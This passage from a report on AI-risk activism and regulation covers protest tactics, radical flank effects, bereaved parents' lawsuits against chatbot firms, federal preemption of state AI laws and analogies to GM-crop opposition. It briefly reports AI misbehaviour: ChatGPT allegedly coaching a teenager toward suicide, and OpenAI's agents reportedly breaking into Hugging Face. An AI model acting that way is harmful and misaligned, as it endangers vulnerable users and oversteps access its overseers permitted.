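Stop AI's blockades fit this definition well, but hunger strikes do not, because the striker harms nobody else and people can walk past. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how the public sees Reichstadter's and Callender's strikes.

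The experiments also leave out the main benefit of disruption, which is publicity. The researchers described the protest to every participant, but in ordinary life most people never hear about a small moderate protest. Insulate Britain, for example, blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. Social Change Lab points out that the press wrote much more about insulation during the campaign, even though most of the public disliked the group. The government later expanded its funding for insulation, but energy prices had soared by then and are a likelier reason than the protests.

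### Whether radicals help moderates

Moderate groups may gain even when radicals become unpopular. The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) found that donations to moderate civil rights organisations in the United States grew as more radical Black groups became prominent in the 1960s. He called the influence of radicals on moderates, whether helpful or harmful, a radical flank effect.

Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on the climate, and reported the results in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the tactics and demands of another faction in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence.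 Radical demands did not have this effect. The moderates apparently looked more reasonable by comparison, and participants found it easier to identify with them.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, more than they had before. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

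The rise is small, and the survey cannot rule out other causes, such as a United Nations climate summit that took place in the same month. But the result agrees with the experiments and gives no sign that the motorway protests hurt Friends of the Earth.

The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam applied this idea to AI after the attack on Altman's home. He told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible, and that the movement was "gaining visibility and leverage, even as this radical fringe is criticized".

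### Violence and the 1968 election

The best evidence on real violence gives moderates more reason to worry. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, polls and county election results after nonviolent protests with those after protests in which protesters started violence.

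Nonviolent protest drew attention to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near such protests. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and disorder.

Places with violent protests might already have differed from others, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the protests' effect, as the Tea Party study did. Many violent protests followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but they were less likely where it rained. He estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

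The range is wide, and other cases have gone differently. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that voters near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more supportive of spending on public schools. Both studies also concern mass protests against racial injustice, whereas prosecutors accuse one man of attacking Altman's home. Wasow's finding about news coverage probably carries over best. After the attack, Goldman's article described PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions" about radicalisation, in a week when Elmore had hoped to talk about regulation.

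### How the findings fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The table separates disruption from violence and lists the apparent effects of each.

| Outcome | Disruption, such as a road blockade | Violence started by protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rises | Rises, but much of it goes to crime and disorder |
| Support for the group responsible | Falls | Very likely falls |
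| Support for the cause | Fell in most of Feinberg and colleagues' experiments | Fell in 1968, but rose in one later case |
| Support for moderate groups | Rose slightly in Britain | Rose in experiments that described the groups separately |

So Stop AI could lose supporters by blocking doors, and PauseAI could gain some as a result. An attack could make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, but it could also persuade legislators that extremism is the urgent problem.

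No published poll appears to isolate the April attack's effect on opinion of AI risk advocates. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI even more negatively, on balance, than the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. That poll measured opinion of the technology, and voters could dislike both AI and its opponents. The Blue Rose surveys of January and March 2026 came before the attack. By September, when pollsters asked again about AI's importance, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Coxon's resignation soon followed.

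Researchers could still run an experiment by splitting a random sample into three groups. One group would read a news report about the attack, another would read the same report with PauseAI's condemnation added, and the third would read an unrelated report. All three would then answer questions about PauseAI, AI regulation and the danger of extinction. Comparing the first two groups would test whether condemning an attack helps.

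### How the public tells groups apart

Moderates can benefit from a contrast with radicals only if people know the two groups are different. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiments read a description of each faction, and Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. Most people, however, have probably never heard of PauseAI.

An attack can help or hurt a moderate group, depending on how many people confuse the group with the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack raises support for the group by 3 points among people who can tell the two apart and lowers it by 10 points among those who cannot. If 10% of the public confuse them, the group gains 1.7 points overall. If 40% do, it loses 2.2 points. It breaks even at about 23%.

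PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Goldman's headline described both as "anti-AI groups". PauseAI's supporters dislike that label because many of them are enthusiastic about most technology and object only to the most powerful general systems. They had already complained about it to Transformer, which updated its guide in November 2025 to clarify that not all the groups oppose every form of AI.

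Expelling people helps less than one might expect, because people remember who started an organisation much better than who left it. Elmore said of Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out". Stop AI said in April that it had removed both men in 2025 after what it called "provocative statements regarding violence", although Reichstadter was publicly calling for nonviolent action that December. Yet thezvi, who follows the field closely, still called him "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter" after the attack, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group. When police arrested him outside Anthropic in November 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identified him as Stop AI's co-founder.

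Critics also point to links between individuals. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then quickly parted with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. A year later, Weiss-Blatt supported her criticism of Elmore by citing Sherman's interview with Elmore in a 2024 documentary.

Prompt condemnation is necessary but does not prove much. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on the day it happened, and PauseAI and Stop AI also condemned it. Almost any organisation would do the same, whatever its members privately thought, so the statement barely changes a sceptic's mind, though silence would have been far more revealing.

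A rule that a group enforced before anything went wrong is better evidence, because the group has to give something up to enforce it. PauseAI lost two of its most committed activists by refusing to break the law. It also vets its volunteers, according to Elmore, but its Discord server is open to anyone. This makes recruiting easy, but it also lets a stranger's messages become part of the group's public record. Closing the server would reduce that risk but shut out frightened people whom moderates might talk out of violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it can "give people something other than violence to do".

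Moderates can more easily control where and when they protest. The November 2026 rally outside Anthropic took place at the same site and on the same day as a blockade, and Pho's headline was about the arrests.

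## Parents, unions and churches in the campaign for AI rules

Since 2024, parents who believe chatbots contributed to their children's deaths have sued AI companies, testified to Congress and lobbied for new laws. Few people would see these grieving parents as extremists. Unions, churches and conservative broadcasters have joined some of their campaigns. AI risk groups have worked alongside them, partly in the hope that officials who listen to parents will also listen to warnings about extinction.

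### The families' lawsuits and testimony

In autumn 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, which play invented characters. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide.

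Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, along with a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe, whose son was alive but in residential treatment. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, called the session lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety.

The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam had. Garcia said Character.AI would not let her read her son's last messages because it considered them trade secrets. Doe said the company had forced her into private arbitration, citing a contract her son had supposedly signed at 15, which capped its liability at $100.

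Doe asked for outside certification of AI products before release and for the right to sue in open court. Raine wanted OpenAI either to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or to withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

### Why senators believed them

The parents had moral legitimacy because they had suffered the harm they described. They also needed very little technical knowledge. Raine could read out what the chatbot had written to his son without having to explain how a language model works. The families are seeking damages, but hardly anyone would suspect them of inventing a concern about chatbots to make money.

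Companies have few good answers to such witnesses. The subcommittee's chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to attend or send someone, but nobody came. Doe had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept her son off social media, which makes it hard for a company to blame poor parental supervision.

The Democrat Dick Durbin said his committee had once voted unanimously on children's online safety because families came to testify, and "what was an issue far away came close to home".

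The testimony was better evidence of what the chatbots wrote than of what caused the deaths. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Three families also cannot show how common such harm is, but two expert witnesses helped address that question. One of them, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported tests in which researchers posed as teenagers and mentioned suicide to Meta's chatbot. Only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help.

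### What companies and legislators did

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT later that month. Raine cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed them within minutes (*Questions for the Record*, 2025). In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, but said this was because few people still chose the model.

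The lawsuits probably contributed to the first changes, since they threatened the companies directly and OpenAI acknowledged flaws in its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. But regulators were also asking questions by then. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, and many of their claims resembled earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By December the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

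States legislated before Congress. In October 2025 California required companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day, saying it might stop minors from using chatbots at all. By August 2026 legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warned against "moral panic" and argued that many of these bills copied age checks and bans that had not worked for social media. Companies have mostly tried to shape the laws rather than block them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, described how companies sought wording that would exempt some of their main products.

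In Congress, the Raines and Garcia pressed for the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on chatbots and children. They wrote to committee leaders and planned to attend the session on the bill, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). In June 2026 the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 to 117. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, noted that the package left out a duty of care, which senators considered essential. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own.

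### What Mothers Against Drunk Driving changed

Bereaved parents have changed American law before. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a driver with previous drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. President Reagan signed the law, although his administration had first objected that the drinking age was a matter for the states.

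The federal road safety agency estimates that alcohol-related traffic deaths fell from about 26,000 in 1982 to about 17,000 in 2004. Other traffic deaths rose from about 18,000 to 26,000 over the same period, so safer cars cannot explain the fall.

It is harder to say how much of this MADD caused. The economist Thomas Dee estimated in 1999 that the higher drinking age had cut traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds by at least 9%. But Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009) found that any benefit came from states that had raised the age before the federal government pressed them to, and that it soon faded. MADD's influence on police, judges and drivers may have mattered more than its best-known law, but that influence is hard to measure.

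### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

Concerns about child safety also helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied some federal broadband money to states' compliance. Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies considered the ban their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

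More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, and 40 state attorneys general wrote to oppose the moratorium on state AI enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Consumer groups told their members to call their senators, and Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium from the populist right.

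Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the ban would undermine state laws protecting children online. She and Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main defender, agreed to shorten it to five years, but she then abandoned the deal and sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate passed her amendment by 99 to 1.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted for the amendment after his compromise collapsed. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. If he was right, the coalition may have won by changing one senator's mind. Unlike campaigners for new AI laws, the coalition was also defending existing policy, because states could already regulate AI. Baumgartner and colleagues found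 that existing policy is very hard to overturn.

### Later attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's. Neither an executive order nor an agency's statement is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither can cancel a state law.

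Pressure can lead states to weaken their AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled.

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

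The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act, now the leading bill. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors. On 19 November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones.

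### Why agreement between opponents is informative

Legislators cannot study every bill, so they look at who supports each one. Endorsements are more informative when they come from groups that usually disagree.

Suppose a legislator sees 100 good bills, which would help most of the public, and 100 bad ones, which would help only one side. A union endorses 80 of the good bills and 40 of the bad ones that suit its members. Its endorsement raises the chance that a bill is good from 50% to 67% (80 of 120). If another union with the same interests endorses the same bills, the legislator learns nothing more. But few bad bills would suit both the union and a conservative church group. If both endorse 64 of the good bills and only 5 of the bad ones, a bill they both endorse has a 93% chance of being good (64 of 69).

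A mixed coalition also offers political protection. A Republican who votes with Bannon and a teachers' union is harder to attack from either side.

Research on lobbying gives this idea some support. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz studied several thousand bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from a wider range of interests. Neither the number of supporters nor the size of their campaign contributions predicted whether a committee took up a bill. This is a correlation, and groups may choose to support bills that already look likely to advance.

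In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk examined 50 policy issues in five European countries and found that the benefit of a diverse coalition depends on public attention. Diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones on issues the public cared about but worse on obscure issues, perhaps because members of uniform coalitions found it easier to agree and legislators had less need for evidence of broad support. A mixed alliance on AI may therefore become more useful as the public pays more attention to AI.

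### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced the most ambitious attempt at such an alliance. Representatives of the alliance's member groups had drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration has 33 principles.

To reduce catastrophic risk, the signatories want a ban on superintelligence, which the October 2025 statement also demanded, along with mandatory off-switches and a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control. They also want developers to test chatbots before release for their effect on suicidal thoughts, label AI-generated content and accept legal liability for defects. Under their proposals, executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children could face criminal penalties.

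The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI and ControlAI signed too. Individual signatories include Garcia, Bannon, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals.

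This alliance is much broader than any that an AI risk group has built alone. But the full list is less impressive than its best names, because it also includes a network for research into extraterrestrial intelligence and a travel website, and some organisations appear twice. A legislator would learn more from the teachers' union's signature than from many of the others combined.

A signature also does not show which of the 33 principles a group cares about. Bannon and the teachers' union may have signed for different reasons. Project Liberty Institute, which supports the declaration, said the parts on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy, and groups that agree on the principles could easily disagree over a specific bill.

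In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. The institute also began an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

### Which warnings mobilise people

Voters supported a prohibition on superintelligence almost as strongly as child protection, but they may not be equally willing to act on both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each participant picked the most and least compelling of four messages. This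 method, called maxdiff, is the one Blue Rose used to rank issues.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who liked it more than others did, it ranked fourth of six. The three messages about children scored most consistently, so the exact wording mattered less. In the researchers' focus groups, however, participants worried about work but rarely connected it with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

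Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported Adam Raine's death. They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to imagine a disaster unlike anything they have experienced, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child.

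The researchers are not neutral. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI and later signed the declaration. In the paper, the researchers argue for mobilising people on everyday concerns to create demand for broader rules. Their bias doesn't invalidate the test, since each message appeared about 3,500 times and existential risk clearly lost.

The more serious problem is that the test measured which message people found compelling, not whether they would sign a petition or call a senator. It also made people choose between messages, so a warning that came last could still persuade people who saw it alone. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised concern about it. The test took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the results may now understate the effect of such warnings, especially when they come from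 an insider.

### The dispute over building a movement

People who join the campaign because of jobs or children may want something other than what AI risk groups want. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht gives this as one reason not to build a mass movement. He argues that a popular movement would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies, and that those causes could then take it over. Politicians could satisfy the movement with rules that sound tough on AI but do little about catastrophic risk.

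He also thinks a movement would get stuck on outdated demands. Researchers' understanding of which policies would help keeps changing, and he argues that a campaign built around pausing at GPT-4's level would already be unworkable. Experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but if a movement does so, supporters who marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no comparable way to see whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen.

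Leicht's third concern is credibility. He believes senators voted 99 to 1 because they thought opposition to the ban was genuine. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial. Senators care little about the votes of 5,000 activists, but they treat the activists as a sign of what many more people think. Activists are a poor sign of that if someone recruited them. He also thinks a movement's mistakes would hurt the experts who advise officials. He would prefer small groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images.

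PauseAI US and Social Change Lab disagree, Transformer reported. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US said his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. He thinks a pause is already popular, so the group's job is to turn that support into action. He also wants to keep the message bipartisan because he has seen climate change divide American voters by party.

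De Simone's condition would help prevent capture, because someone who joins out of concern about jobs must still support a pause. But it does not solve the problem of outdated demands and may worsen it, since a group that selects members for their support of one policy will find it hard to change that policy.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said some technical and policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects and are "very rude and dismissive" about involving people. She considers the fear of polarisation more reasonable. Her view has some support from the climate movement, which made a distant danger easier to grasp by connecting it with present harms such as traffic pollution.

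Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Parents, actors and teachers have the separate identities that Leicht recommended, and they are credible partly because nobody thinks AI risk donors invented their concerns. But the declaration brought them together under an AI risk organisation, which is close to what he feared. The Future of Life Institute has gained wider support but has also given opponents a reason to call that support manufactured.

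### Whether child safety helps the case on catastrophic risk

Some of the parents' demands would help both causes. For example, a law requiring outside tests before release could cover suicide as well as loss of control. Raine also accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat its competitors. A year later Coxon, who had far more inside knowledge but had not suffered a loss like Raine's, made a similar complaint about racing.

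Working on child safety can also give AI risk groups access to officials. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion apps. An official who has found the institute useful on chatbots may be more willing to meet with it about superintelligence.

Some legislators already work on both the harms parents describe and the risk of losing control of AI. Two weeks after parents testified at the September 2025 hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had also attended, introduced a bill to make developers of advanced AI submit their systems for federal testing, including tests for loss of control. The two senators had proposed a licensing system for AI in 2023, so their interest predates the parents' testimony.

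The FRONTIER Act is stronger evidence that the benefit is limited. Its original text left state laws protecting minors in place but restricted the state rules that matter most to people worried about catastrophe. Legislators could therefore side with parents on chatbots and with developers on advanced AI. Trahan's revision would protect both kinds of law, but the change of party control in the House probably explains the revision better than sympathy for the families does.

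Companies have good reason to encourage this separation. Character.AI could stop teenagers from using open-ended chat and keep its adult customers, but a developer that accepted a ban on superintelligence would give up what it was founded to build. Child safety bills may even take up the little time Congress has for AI, which is the reverse of the complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

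A parent who has lost a child has a right to be heard on the product involved, but the loss does not make her an authority on whether a future AI system will escape control. Lightner, who founded MADD, also saw limits to her cause. She left in the mid-1980s and later complained that the organisation had become hostile to drinking in general.

Garcia's signature on the declaration can therefore help an AI risk group get a hearing, but the group still has to provide its own evidence about superintelligence. The teachers' union could help more by sending its lobbyists to argue for the prohibition, because that would take time and political favours it could otherwise use for schools.

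## Public opposition to GM crops in Europe and to data centres in the United States

Companies have more trouble getting the rules they want when voters are paying attention. In the late 1990s, European campaigners used public anger over food to win a halt on new genetically modified (GM) crops that lasted more than five years. More recently, American residents have stopped or delayed dozens of data centres, which AI companies use to train and run their models. Most of these residents worry about bills, water and noise, so their success may do little to help people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

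### Why business does best when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined why France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had such different rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes control of a company against its managers' wishes. He concluded that the party in government made little difference, and that managers of large firms got the rules they preferred in all four countries.

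Culpepper thinks the managers won because the issue had low salience, meaning that the average voter cared little about it compared with other issues. When salience is low, politicians have no reason to learn the details, so they defer to managers, who already know them. Governments also let companies help write the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a 1997 Dutch committee chaired by a former chief executive. Companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats on it, but unions did not. Companies ignored its forty voluntary recommendations, and managers kept their takeover defences, which they had wanted most.

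Expertise and access count for less once the public pays attention to an issue, because politicians can win votes on it and reporters have a reason to learn the details. For example, after the Swiss airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public found out how much the managers of failing companies earned. Campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" (Morgan and Ibsen 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

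Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion supported its position.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that richer sides won only about half the time, even though most of the issues they studied were obscure. This finding can be reconciled with Culpepper's argument that managers succeed largely because officials respect their knowledge, which spending figures don't measure.

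Business can still win when the public is watching, mainly through structural power, the ability to decide where to invest. Swiss business associations warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive investment away, and voters rejected the tax. German banks helped loosen European rules on how much capital they had to hold by persuading smaller firms that the rules would make loans scarce. But similar warnings failed in Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, where Leave campaigners dismissed them as "Project Fear".

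Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, added that loud attacks on business can leave private deals untouched. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government put punishing taxes on foreign banks but still looked after German carmakers. Culpepper also worried that public attention helps weaker groups only when people get roughly the same news, which is less true now than when he wrote the book.

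### How Europeans turned against GM food

GM food initially found willing buyers in Europe. In early 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well.

That March, British ministers announced that ten people with a new, fatal brain disease had probably caught it from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. BSE gave people a good reason to doubt official assurances about food, even though it had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

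Later in 1996, American soya began to arrive in European ports with GM and conventional beans mixed. A large share of processed food contains soya, so shoppers could no longer avoid GM ingredients as easily as they could avoid the labelled purée. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

Campaigners against GM food included environmentalists, consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations. Their protests were often small, and some were staged for photographs. Activists dressed as superheroes took over offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit in Rome. In July 1999 the head of Greenpeace in Britain and 27 others cut down a trial crop of GM maize. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage the next year, whereas the San Francisco jury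 convicted Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI.

Monsanto spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998. Support for GM food kept falling, according to the company's own polling, which Greenpeace obtained and published.

### Why supermarkets gave way first

Between March 1998 and spring 1999, Britain's major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman argues that competition between the chains made them vulnerable. Each sold food under its own name and feared losing customers to the others.

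A supermarket can have good reason to give in to opponents of GM crops even if most of its customers don't care. Suppose replacing GM soya costs a chain £2 million a year, and the chain loses £5 million in annual profit for every 1% of customers who leave. It should replace the soya if it expects to lose more than 0.4% of its customers by keeping it. GM soya mainly helped farmers, so hardly any shoppers would leave because it was gone.

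Monsanto didn't sell to shoppers, so a consumer boycott of the company couldn't have hurt it much, but campaigners could hurt it by putting pressure on supermarkets. AI risk advocates have no obvious equivalent to the supermarkets, because AI companies sell directly to users who find the product helpful. A supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya at little cost, but a business that relies on a chatbot would lose something it values by giving it up.

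### The halt in approvals

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although it never passed a law to stop approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until Europe had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the council of national governments, and 26 were enough to block a decision.

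This helped the campaigners because they didn't have to persuade every government. They also had allies in office, including Green parties in several countries. Approvals eventually resumed after the EU adopted the stricter rules, but few farmers planted the crops. In 2018 Europe grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, while the United States grew them on more than 70 million.

The American case fits Culpepper's theory, since the same companies sold similar crops in the United States with little public attention. But Americans had not been through the BSE crisis, and no group of states could block a federal approval, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from salience.

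### Whom the public trusted

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people in the 1990s whom they trusted to tell the truth about biotechnology. They trusted consumer and environmental organisations much more than national governments, and industry ranked at or near the bottom.

People may have opposed GM food because they trusted its critics, or trusted the critics because they already disliked GM food. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) examined three sets of British survey data and suggested that trust in the regulators mostly expressed what people already thought about GM food. If the same is true of campaigners, a group can become more trusted simply because the public comes to agree with it, even if nobody learns more about its expertise or honesty.

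### What scientists found about GM crops

Scientific bodies considered GM crops less dangerous than the public did. In *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010), the European Commission drew on more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that food from approved GM crops was less safe to eat.

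One of the campaign's best-known pieces of evidence was weak. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown poorly. The Royal Society reviewed his data the following year and judged the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion.

The campaigners were right about some things. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects among GM beet and oilseed rape than among conventional crops, because of the weedkillers farmers used on the GM crops. The demand for labels was also reasonable, since people can want to know what they are eating even if it is safe.

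The campaigners against GM crops won a great deal of public legitimacy, and changed policy for years, while making health claims that the evidence did not support. Public legitimacy therefore doesn't show that a claim is true. A poll in which most people fear superintelligence gives politicians a reason to listen to AI risk advocates, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous.

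### How many data centres opponents have stopped

American opposition to data centres grew even faster than European opposition to GM food. The Associated Press noted in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026) that few people had heard of a data centre two years earlier.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the source of the most widely quoted figures, counted at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. These projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly the total for all of 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in 49 states by the end of March.

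The growth then slowed. According to Data Center Watch figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the number of groups reached 843 in the second quarter, while the number of affected projects fell to 45. Those 45 were still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports third-quarter figures from a different tracker, Relae, which counted only projects that community pushback had stopped.

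| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae left out delays, so the last row doesn't show that opposition faded over the summer. Relae counted 16 stopped projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped another four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

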